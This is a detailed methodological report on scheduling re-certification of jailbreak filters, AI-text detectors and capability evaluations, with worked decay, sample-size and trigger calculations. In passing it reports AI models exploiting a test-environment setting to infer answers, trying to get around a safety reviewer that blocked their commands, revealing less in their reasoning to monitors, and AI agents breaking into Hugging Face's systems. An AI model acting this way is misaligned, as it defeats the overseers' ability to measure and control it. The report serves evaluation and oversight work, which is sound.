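Makers of medical software may want to retrain it often, and a full regulatory review of every version would be slow. Since a 2022 change in US law, they can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, along with the product. The FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI software recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

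For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to be tested on scans not used in training, and to detect at least 90% of strokes with false alarms on no more than 5% of healthy scans. Under the plan, the maker can release the retrained program without another application only if it meets both limits. A change that the plan doesn't cover may need a new application.

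Setting the limits in advance prevents the maker from choosing them after seeing the results, or from using a better detection rate to hide a rise in false alarms. Anthropic published no false alarm figure for its retrained Fable 5 cybersecurity classifier, but a plan like this one would have required it to keep false alarms within a set limit.

The plan protects less against changes outside the software. If a hospital buys a new scanner but the software's maker doesn't change the software, no planned change triggers the tests. The maker still has to handle complaints and report serious injuries, but a missed stroke may not lead to a complaint about the software. AV-Comparatives' calendar-based tests deal with outside changes better, because they expose every product to new attacks whether or not its maker has changed it.

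## Setting a re-certification schedule

The laws and company policies in the previous section mostly set deadlines for reports and reviews, so operators have to decide for themselves how often to re-validate their classifiers and evaluations. The procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim that rests on the instrument.
2. Set the highest error that the claim can tolerate.
3. Estimate how fast the instrument decays, and whether it does so gradually or in jumps.
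4. Choose a maximum interval between tests, and the triggers that call for a test sooner.
5. Fix the sample size and the pass mark before testing.
6. Name the person who can suspend the claim.

Developers already do part of the first step for dangerous capabilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they specify in advance, in their safety frameworks, which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills make and use biological weapons. A claim about a classifier needs the same precision. An example is "version 3 of the filter misses at most 2% of single-prompt English jailbreaks sent to our current chatbot, at a 0.1% false alarm rate." From this wording, the operator can also see that the claim would no longer apply with a new chatbot, a second language or a new filter version.

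The acceptable miss rate for a classifier depends on how much damage each miss does and how many harmful prompts the operator expects. At 1,000 a day, a 2% miss rate lets 20 through, which may be acceptable for spam but not for help with weapons. For a capability evaluation, the equivalent limit is the score above which evaluators can no longer rule out the dangerous ability.

### Gradual decay in a jailbreak filter

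The frozen jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues tested went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% in nine months, a rise of about 0.6 percentage points a month. Suppose that an operator runs a similar filter and tolerates a 2% miss rate. The filter reaches that limit after

t = (tolerated miss rate − current miss rate) / monthly rise = (2 − 0.2) / 0.59 ≈ 3 months

The interval between tests has to be shorter than this, because the filter keeps decaying while people repair it. If testing, retraining and releasing a new version takes a month, the operator should start a test every two months.

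The 2% tolerance and the one-month repair time are invented. The calculation also assumes that the miss rate rises steadily, that attacks change as fast as they did in 2023, and that each retraining brings the miss rate back to 0.2%. If the miss rate rose twice as fast, the filter would reach its limit in about six weeks, and the operator would have to start each test after two weeks. It is safer to begin with a short interval and lengthen it once several tests have shown slow decay.

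### Sudden decay in a text detector

Detectors trained only on past model versions failed badly on 2 of the 20 new versions that Nakajima and Mizuno tested. If every release carries the same 10% risk and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n unchecked releases breaks the detector is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The study's 23 versions came out over 38 months, or about seven a year. The chance that a detector breaks within seven releases is about 52%, so a detector tested once a year is about as likely as not to break between tests.

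Testing at each release also works better than spacing the same number of tests evenly. Seven tests a year would be 52 days apart, so a break would go unnoticed for 26 days on average. If the operator instead tested within three days of each release, a break caused by that release would go unnoticed for three days at most.

The 10% risk per release is an estimate from only 20 releases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. That puts the chance of at least one break in seven releases between about 8% and 93%. The risk also depends on what counts as a break. The median detection rate for the other 18 versions was 95.4%, so an operator who needed to catch at least that share of AI-written text would count about nine of them as failures too. With 11 failures in 20 releases, the chance of at least one break in two unchecked releases would be 80%.

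Nakajima and Mizuno recommend re-verifying a detector at every release, on earlier model versions as well as the new one. They also cite evidence that the period of a model's active use in scientific writing has shortened with each release year. Some models could therefore be released and fall out of use between two annual tests.

Release-based testing can miss a model that a company updates without announcing it, or one that authors adopt but the operator doesn't track. The operator also needs to test at fixed intervals to catch these cases.

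### Lead time for a capability evaluation

Developers can often retrain a stale classifier in weeks, but a new capability evaluation may take much longer to build. The schedule therefore has to include a date for starting work on the replacement evaluation.

Suppose that the best model scores 55% on a test, that a new generation arrives every three months and gains 15 points, and that the test stops being useful at 85%. The test has two generations left, or six months. If a replacement takes eight months to build, the team should have started two months ago. The score at which to start is

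useful ceiling − build time × monthly gain = 85 − 8 × 5 = 45%

These numbers are invented, but the pace is realistic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated it fifteen months later. If saturation means a score of about 95%, they gained about 5 points a month.

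A team that starts building new test tasks too late may only be able to report a lower bound on what a model can do. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

The calculation can overestimate how long a test will stay useful. A safety test may stop ruling out danger well before its scores level off. If that happens at 70% in the example, only one generation remains. Scores can also jump at a single release, as they did on the Firefox exploit test. If building a replacement takes longer than one or two model generations, the team should start on it as soon as the current test goes into use.

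### Updating the decay rate

Re-certification intervals based on old data may now be too long. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before it goes through the later stages of training. On a sample of OpenAI's code, this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

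Progress on broader measures has sped up too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics and attributed it to reasoning models.

These figures are a reason to distrust a decay rate measured in 2023. But they describe models, not the tools that check them, so they don't show that a detector will fail seven times as fast, or even twice as fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Teams may therefore have less time to build evaluations that take more work.

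After each test, the operator should calculate the decay rate from the whole history and again from the last two or three windows, then plan with the faster rate. The operator can choose between a straight line, a half-life and a step by fitting each to the older results and checking which best predicts the newest. Epoch AI compared capability trends this way.

Forecasts several intervals ahead are rarely worth making because they depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. *Over eight months of progress in two* calculates that an 87-hour time horizon would reach 11,136 hours if it doubled every month for seven months. If it doubled every two months, it would reach less than 1,000 hours over the same seven months. The analysis warns that the doubling time may not stay constant.

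### Sample size

The operator should choose the number of test items and the pass mark together. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that a filter's miss rate is below 2%. The table shows the most misses a filter can have and still pass at each sample size, and how often filters with different true miss rates would pass.

| Independent test items | Misses allowed | Passes if true miss rate is 0.5% | Passes if it is 1% | Passes if it is 2% |
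|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 600 | 6 | 97% | 61% | 4% |
| 1,200 | 15 | Over 99% | 84% | 3% |

A filter that misses 2% fails on all three samples. On the smallest, a filter that misses 0.5% also fails more than half the time, which would lead to a lot of unnecessary retraining.

A filter can be within its tolerance and still fail the test. In the jailbreak example, the expected miss rate after two months is 1.4%, and a filter with that rate would pass the 600-item test only about one time in four. The operator should therefore plan to retrain at every scheduled test, or test monthly.

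A check at a new release can be much smaller if it only needs to catch a collapse in detection. An operator could have the new model rewrite 30 texts, run the detector on them, and count six or more misses as a failure. A detector that still misses 5% would fail well under 1% of the time, whereas one that did as badly as the detectors did on GPT-5 would miss about 22 texts. But a detector whose miss rate had risen to 20% would fail only 57% of the time. Passing is therefore a reason to keep using the detector until the next full test, and does not renew the claim.

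The standard error that Akhtar and colleagues use, calculated from the full number of items, shows how close a capability evaluation score can safely be to the limit. A score of 80% on 100 items has a standard error of 4 points, so the true score could plausibly be above an 85% limit. With 400 items, the standard error is 2 points.

### Triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could avoid it |
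|---|---|---|---|
| New release | Sudden failure on a new model generation | Unannounced updates, new attacks on old models | Call the release minor |
| Better tools or prompting | Higher scores from an existing model | Techniques that only attackers know | Stop looking for better tools |
| New input type | Inputs that the last test did not include | New attacks through existing inputs | Difficult if the feature is public |
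| Incident | Failures that have already done damage | Failures that nobody reports | Define "incident" narrowly |
| Drift signal | Changes in real traffic | Rare attacks and confident errors | Raise the alarm limit |
| Training compute | Large models, before release | Gains from better algorithms or tools | Under-report or relabel the computing |

A release is usually the easiest of these to see, but companies can dispute which releases are significant. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar problem in defining which work at an AI company counts as making models more capable. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works if companies relabel their activities. They start with the simplest definition, which counts all of a company's work, and add exceptions only where these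 seem worth the complexity, preferring to include too much rather than too little. Applied to re-certification, this approach would require at least a quick check for every release except those on a short list of exceptions written in advance.

Better tools and prompting deserve their own re-test trigger because they can change what a model can do without a new release. Further training can have a similar effect without a new base model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. A developer that re-tested only after pretraining a new model would have missed this improvement.

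An incident trigger is useful only if its threshold is low enough. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A legal threshold has to limit the number of reports a government receives, but an operator's own trigger can be much broader. It can include any event that a classifier or monitor should have flagged but didn't, even if the event caused no harm.

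### Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is appealing as a trigger partly because developers can plan a test around it before a model exists. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives strong evidence against relying on it alone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that required new tests only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed those models.

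backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about these figures, notes that they include reinforcement learning, so a rule could not have caught the models by counting that stage as well. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* also finds compute an increasingly unreliable measure of capability. Some uses of compute improve a model more than others, and access to web search or a coding environment can improve it after training.

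Compute triggers may still be worth keeping. Epoch AI says they have advantages most alternatives lack, and suggests reassessing them periodically and combining them with evaluations. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In the forum thread, Vladimir_Nesov replied that a lot depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations. These figures are guesses, but they suggest a threshold could keep working if someone lowered it as algorithms improved.

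Outsiders may also be able to audit compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip-hours behind every workload, along with details such as the model and the data. The paper argues that companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. It would be much harder to audit a company's judgement that its new model is not "significantly more capable" than the last.

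OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would be based partly on pretraining loss. A re-certification trigger based on loss would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations does not. But Kaplan objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the training stage that distinguished o3 from GPT-4o.

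Loss can also be manipulated. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones.

Both measures are more useful for planning than for deciding whether an old result still holds. An evaluation team can treat the start of an unusually large training run, or an early drop in loss, as a sign that it needs harder tests by the time the model is ready. The team should then re-test when the model is released or its measured abilities jump.

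### Expiry dates and risk-based triggers

With a fixed expiry date, a claim lapses on a known day unless someone renews it. An auditor needs only the date of the last test, and nobody has to notice a change. But the expiry date may have little to do with risk. Of the two frozen text detectors described earlier, one was nearly useless and the other still worked well at almost the same age.

Risk-based triggers focus re-testing on the changes that matter, but someone has to decide whether an event counts as a trigger, and that person often works for the company whose product the test would delay. Larsen and colleagues argue that a concrete metric is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that either way a competent third party should judge compliance. A fixed date is even more concrete because a company cannot dispute whether it has arrived, but the company can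 still meet the deadline by running an easy test.

The choice between an expiry date and a release trigger depends largely on who can see the changes. Anyone can see when a public language model is released, so an outsider can check a release trigger almost as easily as a date. New malware families and models used only inside a company are much less visible, so an expiry date offers more protection in those cases.

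Operators can combine the two with these rules:

- Every claim has an expiry date, and only a full test can renew it.
- A trigger can bring the date forward but never push it back.
- Public events, such as a release, a new input type or a published bypass, lead to a quick check automatically, whether or not anyone considers them significant.
- Someone outside the product team decides on events that need judgement, such as a drift signal, and records the reason for not testing.
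- A failed quick check suspends the claim until a full test.

For the three examples, the schedule could look like this. The expiry dates for the detector and the evaluation are judgements, not results of the calculations.

| Instrument | Claim expires after | Quick check | Other deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak filter | 2 months | New bypass, new input type, new chatbot version | Finish repairs within a month |
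| AI-text detector | 6 months | Within three days of any major developer's release | Include older model versions in each full test |
| Capability evaluation | 3 months, or the next model generation if sooner | Better tools or more attempts | Start a replacement when the best score reaches 45% |

Someone should also have the authority to suspend a claim. That person should not be responsible for the product's launch date or revenue, and should have a deputy so that someone is available if a detector fails on a weekend. They should be able to suspend a claim without proof that the instrument has failed. If the test is late or its result is unclear, the claim should lapse by default. Otherwise, a company could keep making the claim by delaying the test.

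Outsiders can check whether this happens. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of the company's internal risk assessors. The embedded evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents, so they could point out an expired claim, but the plan as described does not mention a power to suspend one.

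*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Under such a system, a company could set its own expiry dates and triggers for re-certification, and the state could check whether it had followed them. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

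### Costs

More frequent tests take more staff time but leave less time for misses to build up. Suppose that re-certifying and retraining a filter takes 80 staff-hours, and that the operator would spend half an hour of staff time to prevent one missed prompt. The chatbot receives 30,000 harmful prompts a month, and the miss rate rises by 0.6 points a month. Over an interval of T months, the decay causes about 90T² extra misses, so the average monthly cost in staff-hours is

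80/T + 45T

This is lowest at T = √(80/45), or about 1.3 months. Because of the square root, cutting the staff time to a quarter would only halve the best interval. The value of half an hour per miss is arbitrary. For severe harms, the operator should instead set the interval from the tolerated error. If the two methods give different intervals, the operator should use the shorter one.

Tests can also delay releases. If a full test takes two weeks and a developer makes seven releases a year, waiting for each result adds 14 weeks of delay a year. A one-day check for each release adds one week. The developer can also save time by running the full test on a near-final version and repeating only part of it on the released version. This works only if later changes are small, and the developer should write down beforehand which changes would require repeating the full test.

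Test items also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a filter, each with a true miss rate of 2%, and tests them all on the same 600 items. If their errors are independent, the best-scoring version will appear to miss only about 1.2%. The chance that at least one version passes is over a third, compared with 4% for a single version. Similar filters make overlapping errors, so the real effect would be smaller, but the team should still choose a version on one set of items and certify it on another.

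An operator who never reuses certification items needs 3,810 new items a year for six full tests of 600 items and seven quick checks of 30. This is practical for text detectors because a model can produce new rewrites in minutes. Tests of jailbreak filters need new exploits as well as new harmful requests. Replacing every item after each use is unrealistic for capability evaluations, because a skilled person can take days to build and time a single task. The developer can instead keep a small private set for certification, use the rest for routine tracking, and limit how many people and models see the private tasks.

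## Repairing, replacing or retiring a stale instrument

An instrument that fails re-certification may still support a smaller claim, or the original claim after a repair. An operator can choose what to do with it in five steps:

1. Check the test. Confirm that its labels are correct and that it ran the version and threshold in use.
2. Sort the errors by type of item. If most come from one group, narrow the claim to leave that group out.
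3. Try a repair. Retrain a copy of the classifier on current data, or correct the evaluation's faulty items, then test the result on items that played no part in the repair.
4. If the repaired version also fails, replace it with an instrument that relies on different evidence.
5. If no replacement is ready when the claim lapses, withdraw the claim and act as if the instrument did not exist.

Trying a repair before deciding whether to replace an instrument can prevent a lot of wasted work. Retraining on recent images greatly improved the image detector AIDE but helped SAFE far less, so SAFE was the better candidate for replacement.

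A narrower claim is useful only if the operator can tell which items it covers. If a jailbreak filter fails only on images, the company can stop accepting images. A journal gains little from knowing that its detector fails only on text from GPT-5, because it doesn't know which model wrote a given abstract. The narrower claim also needs its own test on fresh items, because an operator who searches ten categories for one where the instrument passes may find one by luck.

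When a developer withdraws its claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to apply the safeguards that the ability would require. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that the model had met the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High capability but could no longer rule it out, so it treated the model as High. After that, the tests were of little use for deciding whether to treat a model as High. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company had retired its hacking challenges and CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, because models had saturated both.

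### Decisions that rested on a failed instrument

A failed test shows that an instrument is inadequate now, but not when it became so. Suppose a filter missed 2% of harmful prompts at its last successful test, two months ago, and misses 20% today. At 30,000 harmful prompts a month, it let through about 1,200 over those two months if the miss rate rose only today, and about 12,000 if it rose just after the last test. The operator can narrow this range by running the old filter on labelled samples of stored prompts from each week.

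The operator can then run the repaired filter over the stored traffic and review what it flags, starting with the most severe harms and the decisions it can still reverse. It can suspend an account or rescan a phone, but it can't take back an answer it has already given. An operator that has promised not to store users' data can't do this review. If the problem is false alarms, the operator should reopen past decisions against people, such as papers a conference rejected because of the detector.

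When a capability evaluation goes stale, the developer should revisit the releases it helped to clear, including those of models cleared by comparison with an earlier model. It should re-test the models still in use, strengthen their safeguards in the meantime, and correct what it has published. OpenAI made a small correction of this kind when it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 19 days after publishing them. It had misconfigured the test, and it recorded the correction in the card's change log.

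### Labelling budgets

The simplest repair for a classifier is to label recent items and retrain it on them. This worked for Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector, but they had correct labels for every prompt, and few operators can label that many. McFadden and colleagues cite an estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google Play, far more than the 80 samples a day that an average company can label.

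Active learning uses a limited labeling budget on the items expected to improve the detector most. These are usually the items with the least certain predictions, so an app with a 52% estimated chance of being malware gets a label before one with a 99% chance. Rejection uses the same uncertainty to decide which verdicts to withhold, as the p-value method described earlier does, and leaves those items to an analyst.

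McFadden and colleagues tested both methods on two collections of Android apps, each with about 4,400 apps a month. They trained detectors on the first year of each collection and tested them on the later years. Their detector, DRMD, learns from rewards for correct verdicts and penalties for wrong ones. The rewards and penalties are ten times as large for malware because only about 10% of apps are malicious. The table compares DRMD's Area Under Time for F1 with that of the best of three conventional detectors in each setting.

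| Labelled per month | Rejected per month | DRMD, 2022–2023 | Best conventional, 2022–2023 | DRMD, 2015–2018 | Best conventional, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The first 50 labels a month, about 1% of the new apps, helped DRMD far more than the next 350. At 80 reviews a day, labeling 50 apps takes less than a day and labeling 400 takes five. The choice of algorithm mattered less than having some labels. With 400 labels a month, a conventional detector clearly beat DRMD on the older collection. The researchers ran each setting once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

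Rejection helps only if the detector's confidence is reliably lower on the apps it misclassifies. On the older collection, rejecting 400 apps a month lowered the best conventional score from 0.53 to 0.50 without labels, and from 0.82 to 0.75 with 400 labels. Rejection also doesn't update the detector, which continues to decay, so it is best used as a stopgap while the operator retrains the detector.

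The analysts' verdicts on rejected items can serve as new training labels. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues had DRMD set the number of apps to reject, then retrained it on those apps. With a high penalty for rejecting, it rejected fewer than three apps a month on the older collection and scored 0.54, worse than with no updates. Guaranteeing 50 labels a month raised the score to 0.68. An operator should therefore set a minimum number of labels rather than let the detector set the number.

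Neither method works well when the definition of harm changes. The detector may assign high confidence to the items whose correct labels have changed, in which case it won't select them for review.

### Forgetting

The text detectors that recognised GPT-5.6 but not GPT-4 show that a detector retrained only on new threats can stop catching old ones. Researchers call this forgetting. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce errors on its training data, so if those data contain only new threats, training doesn't take errors on old ones into account.

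Standard tests can miss this problem. DRMD retrains on a sliding window of the newest apps. Adding this window raised its Area Under Time score in all four settings that McFadden and colleagues tried, although the detector also received more labels in each. But Area Under Time measures performance only on each month's incoming apps, so it would not show that a detector had forgotten an old malware family until that family returned.

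Operators can reduce forgetting by mixing older examples into the training data. They also need to run a regression test on every update, using a fixed set of earlier threats, and compare the old and new versions item by item. Suppose both versions miss the same 17 of 600 old jailbreaks, the old version alone misses another 3, and the new version alone misses another 12. If the versions were equally good, the 15 jailbreaks missed by only one version would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3 only about 3.5% of the time. Comparing only the total misses, 20 and 29, would suggest that the difference could be due to chance.

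OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test to compare models. The share of safe responses fell from the previous model by 5.1 points on requests for disallowed sexual content and by 7.7 points on hateful content, but only the smaller fall was statistically significant. The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to whether an update has done harm.

OpenAI also keeps known jailbreaks for regression tests. It found no material regressions when it tried them on Astra, but a separate search found new ones that worked. A regression test can stop a bad update, but passing it gives little evidence about how a model will handle new attacks.

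Old attacks also exaggerate progress. On a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had made the set with programs instructed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were expected to score low. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which makes Astra's score more credible.

### Repairing an evaluation

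Some evaluations need only better scoring. OpenAI has a set of 60 private questions about practical laboratory knowledge, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many questions, and counting every refusal as correct raises its score to 90%. Its true ability lies somewhere between those two scores, so OpenAI can't use the test to rule out expert-level knowledge.

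A developer may also need to suspend a test while it repairs the scoring. Two of the tests in the GPT-5.4 card measured whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and both gave worse results than they had for GPT-5. After reading the transcripts, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably came from mismatches between the monitor and the grader. It published the results and suspended both tests until it could fix them.

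Developers have an incentive to look for faults in a test only after a bad result, so they should review a sample of good results with equal care. In this case the underlying worry was reasonable, and six months later the company's other tests showed a substantial drop in how much Astra's reasoning revealed.

### Replacing an evaluation

The most direct way to replace a stale test is to add harder items. MLE-Bench, which tests models on machine-learning competitions, now has 72 problems. OpenAI kept the most informative old ones and replaced the rest with competitions from 2025 and 2026. It says the revised version is more informative than the original but closer to saturation, so harder items may not stay useful for long.

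A replacement can also be nearly saturated from the start. The GPT-5.4 card included two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The test items came from the same data as the training items, so they could not measure resistance to new attacks. By September, OpenAI had dropped both tests as saturated and replaced them with an automated attacker, which Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. A test by the company Gray Swan could still measure improvement because it allowed 15 attempts per scenario, and at least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios.

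Tests with hidden items can saturate too. SRE-Bench asks models to work out how a program functions without its source code, and its makers wrote the 19 underlying programs privately. Given four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can extend the life of hidden test items by rotating them. With 300 items, a developer might use 100 at one release, then reuse 30 of those in the next test alongside 70 unused ones. If a new model's gain over older models is much larger on the 30 reused items than on the 70 new ones, the reused items may have leaked.

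Continually refreshed tests work best where new items keep appearing. Astra got a perfect score on the 41 known browser flaws in ExploitBench, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. These flaws will no longer be new to models trained on data from those months.

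Sometimes a test should be retired even though models score low on it. OpenAI retired two biology tests on which Astra scored 0% and 11%. In one, the model had to pick the working proteins from groups of five without being told how many worked. Some early versions of the model inferred the answer from a setting in the test environment that contained the phrase "single_true". The other test scored DNA designs with a prediction program, so a model could do well by copying the program's mistakes.

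Three new tests use unpublished laboratory results. In one, the model predicts how mutations change a protein's function, and Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. But OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 experts, so a replacement test can use better data and still have an uncertain threshold.

Open-ended expert trials have no fixed maximum score. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser while experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some standard protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. A failure would have been weak evidence that Astra couldn't carry out such attacks, because a few long runs can't cover many targets or approaches. Such trials are also hard to repeat, because the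 browser's makers will fix the flaws.

### Keeping scores comparable

When a test changes, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same models. OpenAI did this with a test of whether a model tries to get around a safety reviewer that has blocked its command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on an updated one. If a later model scored 6% on the updated test, comparing that with Sol's original 5% would make the later model look worse, even though it did better than Sol on the same test.

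The same applies to changes in scoring. For the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI began to penalise long answers on HealthBench and recalculated the scores of earlier models. GPT-5.1 Instant beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 50.8 to 47.9 without the penalty, but both scored 49.6 with it.

With several models, a developer can also carry a threshold from one test to another. In this invented example, the old test has a limit of 85%:

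| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 88% | 55% |
| C | 94% | 70% |

The limit lies five-eighths of the way from A to B, so the matching score on the new test is 40 + 0.625 × 15, or about 49%. This works only if both tests measure the same ability and the old limit was sound. The comparison also has to be made before the old test saturates. If all three models scored 99% on the old test, the comparison wouldn't show which score on the new test matches 85%.

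The models used for the comparison should not have influenced the choice of items. OpenAI built its newer tests of responses to harmful requests around cases that existing models handled badly. Those models are almost certain to score low on such a test, which makes it look harder than it would be for a model that wasn't used to select the items.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extend this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses their method for its capability index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

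score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The researchers chose the values that best match the 1,324 known scores. Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero.

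The next table combines their capability estimates for four models with two invented benchmarks. Both benchmarks have a slope of 4, but the old one has a difficulty of 1.5 and the new one 2.5.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score, old | Predicted score, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 60% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 75% | 5% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 98% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 65% |

The old benchmark separates the first two models and the new one separates the last two, but all four are on the same scale. A later model could be placed on that scale without running the old benchmark. If it scored 80% on the new one, its capability would be 2.5 + ln(0.8/0.2)/4, or about 2.85.

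The method needs models with results on several benchmarks. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o had results only on the old test, and o3 and GPT-5 only on the new one, the calculation could not separate the difficulty of the tests from the ability of the models. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models with three or fewer results. They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet, so the scale is least certain for tests a developer has just introduced.

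A single number is also a poor measure of any specific danger. o3 and Grok 4 both have a capability of 2.51, but one could still be much better at virology. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and no point on the scale marks where a model becomes able to help with a weapon. A developer can treat a high score as a reason to run tests for specific dangers, but not as a substitute for those tests.

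Developers could build a separate scale from biology or cybersecurity tests alone. They would need results from many models on several of those tests, and such results are hard to get when the questions are secret and other companies can't run the tests.

### A record for each instrument

The operator should keep a short record for each instrument, so that someone else can tell what it supports and which decisions to revisit if it fails. Here is an invented example for a journal's text detector:

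| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 misses under 2% of fully AI-rewritten biology abstracts, with under 1% false alarms |
| Date | Tested 1 December 2026, expires 1 June 2027 |
| Model versions covered | Twelve named versions, with 50 rewrites from each |
| Error bounds | 6 misses in 600 (at most 2.0%), 20 false alarms in 5,000 (at most 0.6%), both at 95% confidence |
| Triggers | Any major developer's release, a change to the detector, a confirmed miss |
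| Owner | Research-integrity editor, with a named deputy, either of whom can suspend the claim |
| Decisions that rest on it | Abstracts screened since 1 December, with their scores |

These error bounds cover all twelve versions together. If all six misses came from one version, the detector missed 12% of that version's rewrites, so the full record should also list the misses for each version. The operator should keep old entries when the claim changes, because later reviewers have to judge each decision by the claim in force at the time.
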